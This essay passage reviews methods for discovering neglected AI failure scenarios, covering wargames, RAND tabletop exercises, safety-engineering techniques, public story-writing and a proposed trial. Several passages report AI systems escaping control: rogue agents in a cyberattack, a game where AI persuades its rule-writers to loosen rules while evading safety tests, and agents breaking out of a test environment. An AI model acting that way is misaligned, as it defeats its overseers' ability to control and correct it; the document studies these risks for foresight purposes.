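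Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They asked what policymakers need to know, which storylines recur, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Looking for recurring storylines will tend to miss a pathway that appeared in only one of the 43 games. The records were also patchy. Facilitators completed a report form for 17 of the games, on which they rated 11 themes chosen in advance, including espionage, military threats and competition for staff.

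Some findings follow quite directly from the rules. The facilitators observed that governments usually reacted too late to new technology, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Players could have prevented this by acting early, so the fact that they mostly didn't is some evidence, but it isn't independent evidence that real governments are slow.

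The fixed rules also seem to have narrowed the subject. The 21 topics in the 2020 paper included religion, new social movements, the environment, unemployment and social robots, none of which appears in the 12 later storylines. Avin and colleagues admitted that they concentrated on powerful people rather than those with little say. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this choice by saying that teams without advanced AI, or the authority to regulate it, had rarely changed the outcome of early games. That may be true of the real world, but the pattern may also reflect what the facilitators thought such teams could achieve, since a group such as a tenants' union can't affect the ending of a game if the facilitator doesn't believe it could.

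### What the facilitators learned from the players

The facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war. They concluded that a country about to lose might see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attack first. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", particularly under an agreement that let Western countries govern themselves. Players acting as China's government had tended to take safety seriously, at least as much as those acting as the American government.

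This is weak evidence about China. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere (one in Singapore) and eight online. The five conference games were all at effective altruism events, where people already knew a lot about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their mostly Western players felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and doubt that confidence makes a portrayal accurate. The games may therefore show how Europeans and Americans interested in AI imagine a sensible Chinese government.

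Players did challenge the designers on one point. They often objected to a future in which a single company becomes so rich that it effectively controls what happens next. The facilitators accept that this may be a realistic view of markets, but they also suggest that players had trouble imagining extreme outcomes, and cite the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent for such power. Either side could be right, but the facilitators decide whether to report a rejected pathway as a flaw in the scenario or a blind spot in the players.

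Later events revealed some of what the game left out. It focused on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, so start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks and never as the leaders. The designers didn't specifically anticipate ChatGPT, and the game poorly represented companies that give their models away. But the designers had deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and the faster pace proved more accurate.

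They had sped it up partly because Intelligence Rising was also built to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. In early turns, players often worried about privacy, disinformation and biased software, then turned to catastrophes as the AI became more powerful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as evidence that the game broadens people's views. It may well do so, but its technology tree leads to radically transformative AI, which would shift players' attention to catastrophes even if the smaller harms were getting worse. The facilitators acknowledge that they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

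### RAND's exercises are about responses

RAND has published the results of several exercises, and in each the designers supplied the cause of the crisis.

| Exercise | What the designers wrote | What the players mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have built it | A quick way for the government to check technical claims |
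| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | AI agents that nobody controls carry out a huge cyberattack and spread worldwide | A quick way to find out who is attacking |
| Viral Uplift, 10 runs | Someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, and others race to get similar weapons | Better systems for spotting outbreaks early |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes its exercise in the most detail. In the first turn, hacked vehicles, drones and other machines have left 26 people dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players who suspected China treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. Players who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players needed to identify the attacker before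 choosing.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents with no known motives. Real investigators may have to wait much longer to learn this, as they did after the RubyGems flood of May 2026. RAND's players had therefore identified a real weakness a year before the flood. But this finding is about responses, because it applies regardless of why the agents ran out of control.

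A few of the players' comments do add to the pathway. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have taken over much of the telephone and internet network, so any plan that relied on calling companies or allies could fail. Others feared that hostile countries would take advantage of the confusion, or that frightened people would smash machines needed for the recovery. These are all ways a bad situation could become much worse. Smith and colleagues turn them into requests for secure communications, military deterrence and advice to the public, which makes sense in a report about preparedness, but someone looking for new failure stories would have to work backwards from the requests to the causes.

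Analysts from RAND or similar organisations filled 33 of the 50 player places across the four runs. The fourth run had 11 current or former government officials and no analysts. Comparing it with the others would show whether outsiders raise different pathways, but the report mostly combines the four. RAND plans to repeat the exercise with better response options or stronger infrastructure. It could also let players change how the crisis begins.

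Players' existing beliefs affected the results too. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Who is invited could therefore determine what an exercise appears to recommend.

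The virus exercise had the most players, 119 across ten runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exercise about misuse, yet the pandemic begins with an accident. This combination is easy to miss in a risk taxonomy that lists misuse and accidents separately. The scenario's writers supplied it, however, since the accident had already happened when play began. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might abuse them.

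RAND has also run tabletop exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used "FlowGPT", a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The organisers based the exercise on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which gives officials a credible scenario but makes risks missing from that report less likely to come up.

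The designers of both series have ties to AI safety research. A fund linked to effective altruism paid for the early work on Intelligence Rising, and the donors behind RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise included Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Even without donor influence, the exercises can begin with the dangers that safety researchers already write about.

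### When a different government is cautious

The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercises. AI 2027 drew on about 25 of them and on comments from more than 100 people. Some of the pathways in AI 2027 may therefore have come from players, but the writers would need notes from before and after a game to prove it.

One player has described two of the project's exercises. In one, the American president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity won easily. In the other, China's government was the cautious and competent one, and the AI systems won easily.

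The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. China had a good reason to accept a pause proposed by the United States, because America would probably win the race otherwise. But when China proposed one, it had little to offer a country that was already ahead and willing to take the risk. It couldn't even get Brazil's support, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. One of the organisers thought China could still have done better by pushing for a deal earlier and more boldly.

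This is a good reason to vary the casting in any exercise. A designer who always makes the same government cautious could mistake the result of a lucky choice for a general lesson about pauses. But two games aren't enough to show how much the casting mattered, since different players or a bolder Chinese team might have changed the result.

The second game also took an unusual turn when AI systems became persuasive enough to influence the people who wrote their rules, and those people changed the rules to suit the AI. An AI could therefore become dangerous without ever breaking its rules. Unlike in Agent-4's takeover, people made the crucial change themselves. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI avoided.

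At another point, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month. If the missiles leave only 30 units, one month of Taiwan's production goes from 3% of the world's supply to 10%, which makes it much more worth fighting over. A writer might not have thought of this without following the consequences turn by turn.

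These are the best candidates for new pathways in any of the exercises, although they come from one person's recollections. Nobody appears to have checked them against the project's earlier writing. They also depend on the AI player's skill at acting persuasive and on everyone else agreeing to be persuaded. The player who described the game wasn't sure real AI would be as convincing.

The organisers still had to decide how many separate AI systems to represent. A reader of the player's account expected thousands or millions of AI systems with different goals, because each user's instructions would give a model a different task. An organiser replied that the game had allowed for this, but the five largest groups of AI systems held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to important people. That simplification is reasonable for a one-day game, but it makes it harder to discover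 a disaster caused by many small systems, such as the agents that flooded RubyGems.

### What the designers want from an exercise

Girven, who works on RAND's series of exercises, wrote in October 2025 that its goal was "not prediction but preparedness". By then, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Smith and colleagues expect governments to make much of their AI policy during emergencies, so they want officials to practise beforehand. An exercise can provide good practice even if every player has heard the story before. Girven also hopes that the exercises will "identify blind spots". The published results mainly identify gaps in the government's plans.

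Avin and colleagues wanted more surprises, so they told players in the early games that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This is a sensible remedy for the shortage of shocks that Eli Lifland noticed in *AI 2027*.

They also cited research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who compared two ways of predicting decisions in real conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in someone else's position did badly, even if they were experts. Groups that acted out the conflict did much better, but the researchers had told the groups what the conflict was and who was involved. The research therefore supports using role-play to predict how a government would respond to a rogue AI, but gives much weaker support for using it to discover where the next crisis will come from.

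A small change to RAND's format would help. RAND already asks some groups to work backwards from the crisis and say what could have prevented it. The facilitator could also ask how else the same crisis might have started, and someone who hadn't designed the exercise could compare the answers with a list of pathways the designers had written down before the game.

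## Do methods for generating new scenarios find neglected ones?

These methods may find neglected scenarios, but hardly anyone has checked. Researchers have proposed several ways to generate AI failure stories that nobody has written, including diagrams that engineers use to explain failures such as a burst aircraft tyre, and short stories by members of the public. Most of these researchers published their results without comparing them with existing lists. In one study that did make the comparison, much of the output overlapped with an earlier report.

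A method should get credit for a neglected pathway only if the pathway meets three conditions. First, nobody had described it before. Second, people who didn't write it have looked for a step that couldn't happen and found none. Third, someone outside the exercise later acted on it, for example by designing a test, funding a study or writing a rule. The third condition excludes good ideas that nobody reads, but without it a method could succeed just by producing scenarios that nobody uses. It also helps to record who the pathway was new to, because a warning that is familiar to psychiatrists can still be new to an AI company.

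### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that analysts of advanced AI can't list the events whose probabilities they need to estimate. Insurers rarely have this problem. They may not know how many patients a new drug will harm, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

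Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure is meant to move events out of the last group:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, writes one detailed catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
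3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate of the risk.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is a good idea because people who have just written a gripping story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. But the underwriters still have to read the story, and its detail may mislead them, as detail misled professional forecasters in Istanbul.

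The paper includes a formula for what an analyst loses by not speculating. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who doesn't use the procedure has a 25% chance of thinking of it anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate will be too low by:

(1 − 0.25) × 1/200 × $40 billion = $150 million a year

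This shows the value of having thought of the catastrophe, but not how likely the agency is to think of it. The model assumes that every new round moves one more event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A trial would have to test that assumption, since a real team might write five versions of the same pandemic. Carpenter and colleagues accept that writers may prefer events that resemble familiar ones or that they understand well, and suggest using varied teams and auditing how they choose events. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios, which is true, but producing new scenarios is the hard part.

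By design, the model also covers only sudden jumps in risk, not slow changes. It would miss gradual disempowerment, or a benefits system that wrongly accuses people for years. Dark speculation would therefore be least useful for stories with many small causes, which vivid scenarios already crowd out.

The 2025 paper is theoretical and doesn't report a trial. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) was still proposing a trial, based on a US Treasury programme. Each year, the Treasury describes a fictional terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. It has done this 11 times, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

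The Treasury's record is good evidence that hundreds of companies can estimate the cost of an event they have never seen. It is much weaker evidence about their ability to imagine one, because a single office writes the attack scenario, just as RAND's staff write their crises. At one scenario a year, the Treasury would also need decades to match the number of stories already on a forum such as LessWrong.

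### Borrowing from safety engineering

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and recommended or encouraged the use of ten. Three of these are meant for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and risk taxonomies. Sorting known risks into a taxonomy can reveal gaps.

In scenario analysis, a team chooses a few driving forces, combines them into different futures, and asks what could go wrong in each. For example, one force could be whether AI has one leading developer or several, and another whether the best models are openly available. Together they give four futures:

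| | Best models are closed | Best models are open |
|---|---|---|
| **One leading developer** | One company controls access | Everyone can copy the leader |
| **Several leading developers** | Companies race in secret | Nobody can control access |

A team that has to fill every box in a grid can't leave out the close race just because it seems less likely. *AI 2027*, which kept a single leader, would have benefited from this. But the grid contains only the forces that someone thought of. Ten forces with two settings each also give 1,024 futures, so the team soon has to choose again which ones to write. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios written this way come true.

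The fishbone method works backwards from a harm. The team writes the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, adds categories of cause as bones, and keeps asking how each cause might arise. For a burst aircraft tyre, one bone could be machinery. A cause in that category could be mismatched tyres, which could result from a mechanic replacing one old tyre with a newer version.

Working backwards has an advantage over a typical security review because the team doesn't need to begin with an attacker. RubyGems could have started from "we have to stop new sign-ups" and asked what might cause that, though the team might still not have thought of AI agents doing web lookups. If a category is missing, its causes will be missing too, as with the car mechanics' pruned fault trees. The method also handles feedback loops badly, so it suits a race between companies poorly. Koessler and Schuett suggest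 that AI companies try it, since it takes little time, but they don't test it.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts a more demanding technique, system-theoretic process analysis. The analyst draws a diagram showing which people, software and organisations control what, and what feedback each controller gets. For every action, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller took it, didn't take it or took it at the wrong time, and then looks for reasons why each of these might happen.

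They tried the technique on software that warns Dutch doctors about sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system for people with diabetes in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They say the technique can reveal hazards that build up from several small problems and show who could fix them. Their evidence is mainly their own experience using it. That evidence would be more convincing if a second team had spent the same time on the same systems without the diagrams.

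The technique seems well suited to failures in which every part works. For example, a control diagram of the team of AI agents that built sepsis software for Srinivasan and colleagues would have shown that no agent was responsible for checking how many patients the finished software missed. However, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that different analysts using these methods would plausibly find different hazards, and that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard to compare them with.

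### Empty boxes and overlapping lists

Pathway modelling starts later than these techniques because someone has to name the risk first. Chin modelled six commonly discussed risks, three of which AI companies already test for, and says that the list of risks and the pathways are both incomplete.

But Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which someone could use to look for missing ones. Six of them are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether one agent or several cause the harm, whether the chain of causes is linear, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether it is direct or a knock-on effect. Each has two main settings. The seventh, whether people, AI or both are responsible, has three. The number of possible combinations is:

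2⁶ × 3 = 192

Chin's summary leaves some settings open, so the six risks could cover as many as 31 combinations, or about 16% of the total. None of the 31 combines deliberate harm with several agents. Two months after Chin's paper, Anthropic revealed that hackers had divided an espionage campaign among several copies of Claude, which fits a combination that the six risks leave out.

Going through those boxes might therefore have led someone to a real attack before it became public. The attack still wouldn't count as a neglected pathway, because *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had already described safe models being combined to do harm. Many of the other empty boxes probably don't correspond to any plausible scenario. Chin didn't propose using the dimensions this way, but trying it would take little effort.

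Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, did compare their results with earlier work. The three researchers, from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, reviewed published examples and then wrote two detailed scenarios. In one, AI agents trading electricity on a smart grid copy each other and make prices swing, learn to keep prices high without an agreement, and develop their own ways of communicating. In the other, agents in a welfare system end up scoring people even though nobody intended to build a scoring system.

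Darius and colleagues report a "significant overlap" between their risks and those in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They generalised many of the earlier risks and added some they considered new, such as "agent exit" risks. Most scenario writers have done less to compare their work with earlier studies. But Darius and colleagues judged the novelty themselves, and the risks they considered new may appear in work other than the closest earlier study.

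The welfare scenario may be more useful than the new category. Few ethicists write about groups of AI agents, and few safety researchers write about benefit claimants, so either field could miss a pathway that involves both agents and claimants. An easy way to look for more such pathways would be to combine a setting that one field knows well with a cause that the other studies.

### Writing whole futures

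In June 2021, the research group AI Impacts invited people to spend one or two days writing histories of the future. According to *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), participants would write a plausible future, read each other's, criticise the unlikely parts and revise. One sample criticism was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", which is useful to ask of any failure story in which institutions carry on as usual.

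AI Impacts had run two small workshops by October 2021, according to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). It wanted the project's stories to cover more of the range of possible futures and so make people's thinking less biased. But it had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, and it asked writers to keep revising until there were few complaints about realism.

That kind of criticism removes mistakes, but it can also remove strange things that are true. Suppose someone in 2021 had written that AI agents would upload 2,000 software packages to read the agendas of London councils. Another participant would have asked why the agents didn't just open the councils' websites. The writer would probably have cut the episode, although something very like it happened in 2026.

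Daniel Kokotajlo's contribution to the workshop was *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on, aiming for the most plausible future he could describe in that much detail. Eli Lifland later noticed a weakness of this approach in *AI 2027*, which he and Kokotajlo both helped write, namely that a story made of likely steps never includes an unlikely shock. Much of the 2021 story is about AI propaganda, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had covered three years earlier. The workshop's most visible legacy is the format, which *AI 2027* made famous, rather than any particular pathway.

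A later workshop used the same format for a narrower subject. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes how participants wrote five-stage scenarios, then discussed and revised them in groups of three. Every scenario had to run from the present to artificial superintelligence. This suits people who want to know when superintelligence will arrive, but it leaves little room for disasters that happen without it.

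Organisers could fix some of this by giving each writer a randomly chosen condition, such as "no company is ever more than a month ahead" or "the AI does exactly what its owner wants". Critics could then object to the later steps but not to the condition.

### Stories from people outside the field

Kimon Kieslich and colleagues have used scenario writing with much larger groups. In one study, 119 news consumers, technology developers and people who make media content wrote about how generative AI might harm the news. Another study, published in 2024, had 106 Americans write short stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots. In both studies, people's expectations varied with characteristics such as their profession or attitude to AI.

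The chatbot stories are especially valuable because people wrote them before the delusions and suicides that made headlines in 2025. Someone could now count how many describe a user who stops trusting friends or loses touch with reality. A fair test would also require counting the stories about harms that haven't appeared, and making both counts for expert lists from the same period.

Another group of researchers asked 295 members of the public to suggest uses for AI and then imagine the consequences. The participants named harms that complemented the experts' lists, including a loss of trust in AI and in institutions. This result doesn't quite meet the standard for a neglected pathway, because Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy already included damage to institutions, and Kasirzadeh's story about 2040 depends on people no longer trusting what they see.

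The researchers also asked participants what would go wrong if nobody built each application. Risk lists rarely include harms of this kind, such as patients dying because a hospital decided against a useful tool. But the researchers came up with the question, so the answers don't show that participants would have noticed the gap on their own.

People who answer surveys about AI aren't necessarily the people it harms. Claimants in Michigan knew that MiDAS was making false accusations well before researchers included it in a paper about AI failures. A benefits adviser who hears from hundreds of claimants might name more neglected pathways than a representative sample of the public, because the adviser has seen some of them happen.

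AI models can now write scenarios too. For *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca, Pham and colleagues gave 98 people and a language model short descriptions of AI systems and asked for examples of harm. The combined examples were more diverse than those from either source alone, though this may be partly because adding a second list can't reduce the number of different harms. Nine responsible AI professionals said the AHA! tool had shown them harms and affected groups they didn't think they would have come up with. Some also warned that it could produce too many ideas to review.

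Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, ran a closer comparison of how AI agents, experts and lay people imagined the consequences of four uses of AI. The exercise produced 86 to 110 consequences for each use, which came down to 27 to 47 distinct risks, and 290 experts rated the results. In the paper's subtitle, the researchers recommend AI agents for breadth and experts for judgement.

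However, language models have learned from the published lists, so they can produce dozens of risks without including any that are new to a well-read person. They would be more useful if researchers gave them the existing lists and asked only for pathways missing from them.

### Putting worried experts and sceptics together

If people with different assumptions notice different things, making them argue could reveal pathways that neither side would find alone. A forecasting project published in 2024 came close to trying this. It brought together 22 people, some of them experts worried about AI and the rest sceptics, most of whom had excellent forecasting records. The organisers found the worried experts through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

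The two sides spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely converged.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried expert | 25% | 20% |

The organisers had asked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Events in the next few years were therefore unlikely to settle most of the disagreement.

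Participants agreed much more when the organisers asked instead about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave these outcomes a 30% chance and the worried experts 40%. Many sceptics apparently did expect AI to go badly, but more slowly than the first question allowed. The discussions weren't designed to turn that expectation into a failure story, but it would have been worth asking each sceptic to write one.

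In a follow-up, the same organisers interviewed 21 AI experts and three top forecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about the future. On average, the questions that would have an answer by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Few studies in this field properly compare their results with an existing list, as this one does. But "informative" meant that the answer would change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, so a question about an unfamiliar harm short of extinction would have scored badly.

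The project also took place before AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and cooperated in an attack. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether those events changed anyone's mind, and whether the sceptics now worry about something neither side had listed.

### Who tests the models

AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave. Scenario red-teaming is a structured attempt to find what the failure stories themselves get wrong or leave out. This is closer to the term's older military meaning. After Israel failed to foresee the war of 1973, its intelligence service set up a unit to argue against whatever the other analysts believed.

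Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want AI companies to return to something like this. They argue that testers focus too much on flaws in the model and too little on the people and organisations around it. They would first ask, before anyone builds the system, whether the problem needs AI. They also want mixed teams, in which engineers look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with the law, and specialists judge what would happen in a real hospital or bank.

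This is a plausible argument, not an experimental result. There is some evidence that people's backgrounds affect which harms they recognise. Weidinger and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more sensitive to harm when they judged answers about their own demographic group. A company that used only judges from outside the group would have recorded some of those answers as harmless.

That result concerns harms that are visible in a single answer. A new tester can find an insult that the others missed, but can't learn from talking to a chatbot that it has helped put local newspapers out of business. For harms like that, what a company asks its testers to examine matters more than who the testers are.

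### A comparison that would settle it

The results so far are too uneven to rank the methods.

| Method | Compared with earlier lists? | Best candidate for a neglected pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Dark speculation | No trial | None |
| Fishbone diagrams and scenario grids | Proposals only | None |
| Detailed scenarios of interacting agents | Yes, by the writers themselves | "Agent exit" risks |
| Vignettes | No | None |
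| Stories and suggestions from the public | Partly | Loss of trust in institutions |
| Worried experts and sceptics | Only for forecasting questions | Slow harms after 2100 |

No published account follows a candidate scenario far enough to show that anyone acted on it. A fair test of these methods would need a list of known pathways from all four communities, fixed before the test began. Each entry would have to give a cause and the main steps from it to a harm.

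The organisers would then randomly assign teams of four to one of five methods, with equal time for each: dark speculation, fishbone diagrams, vignettes, arguing with a sceptic, or ordinary brainstorming. For each method, half the teams would be AI experts and half would be people such as nurses, benefits advisers and network engineers. This would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, which is impossible if only experts draw diagrams and only the public writes stories.

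The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose brainstorming produces an average of one new and plausible pathway per team, and a good method produces two. If the counts vary as random events usually do, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about this many teams per method:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 2) ÷ (2 − 1)² ≈ 24

The first two numbers are standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing four methods with brainstorming makes a false alarm more likely, and correcting for that raises the number of teams per group to about 34. Five groups of 34 teams would need 680 people. Paying each person $500 for a day's work would cost $340,000, less than a tenth of the annual cost of the Treasury's terrorism programme.

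Judging the results would be harder. Suppose the teams write 1,000 scenarios and 50 are new and plausible. Judges who recognise 90% of those 50 and wrongly accept 5% of the rest would approve 45 good scenarios and about 48 bad ones. Each scenario therefore needs several judges from different fields, who shouldn't know which method produced it. The organisers could also test the judges by including real but little-known failures and detailed stories that contain an impossible step.

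The organisers could test whether anyone acts on the results by sending a random half of the approved pathways to funders and AI companies straight away and the other half two years later. If people started work on many more pathways from the first half in those two years, that would also be good evidence that a missing heading can cause neglect.

AI models allow a quicker test. If a model's training data ends in early 2025, it doesn't include the RubyGems flood or the arXiv papers. Researchers could turn off web search, give such a model the instructions for each method, have it write the same number of scenarios with each, and count how many of the later failures appear with their main steps. This would show which method helps a language model most, but people might do better with a different one.
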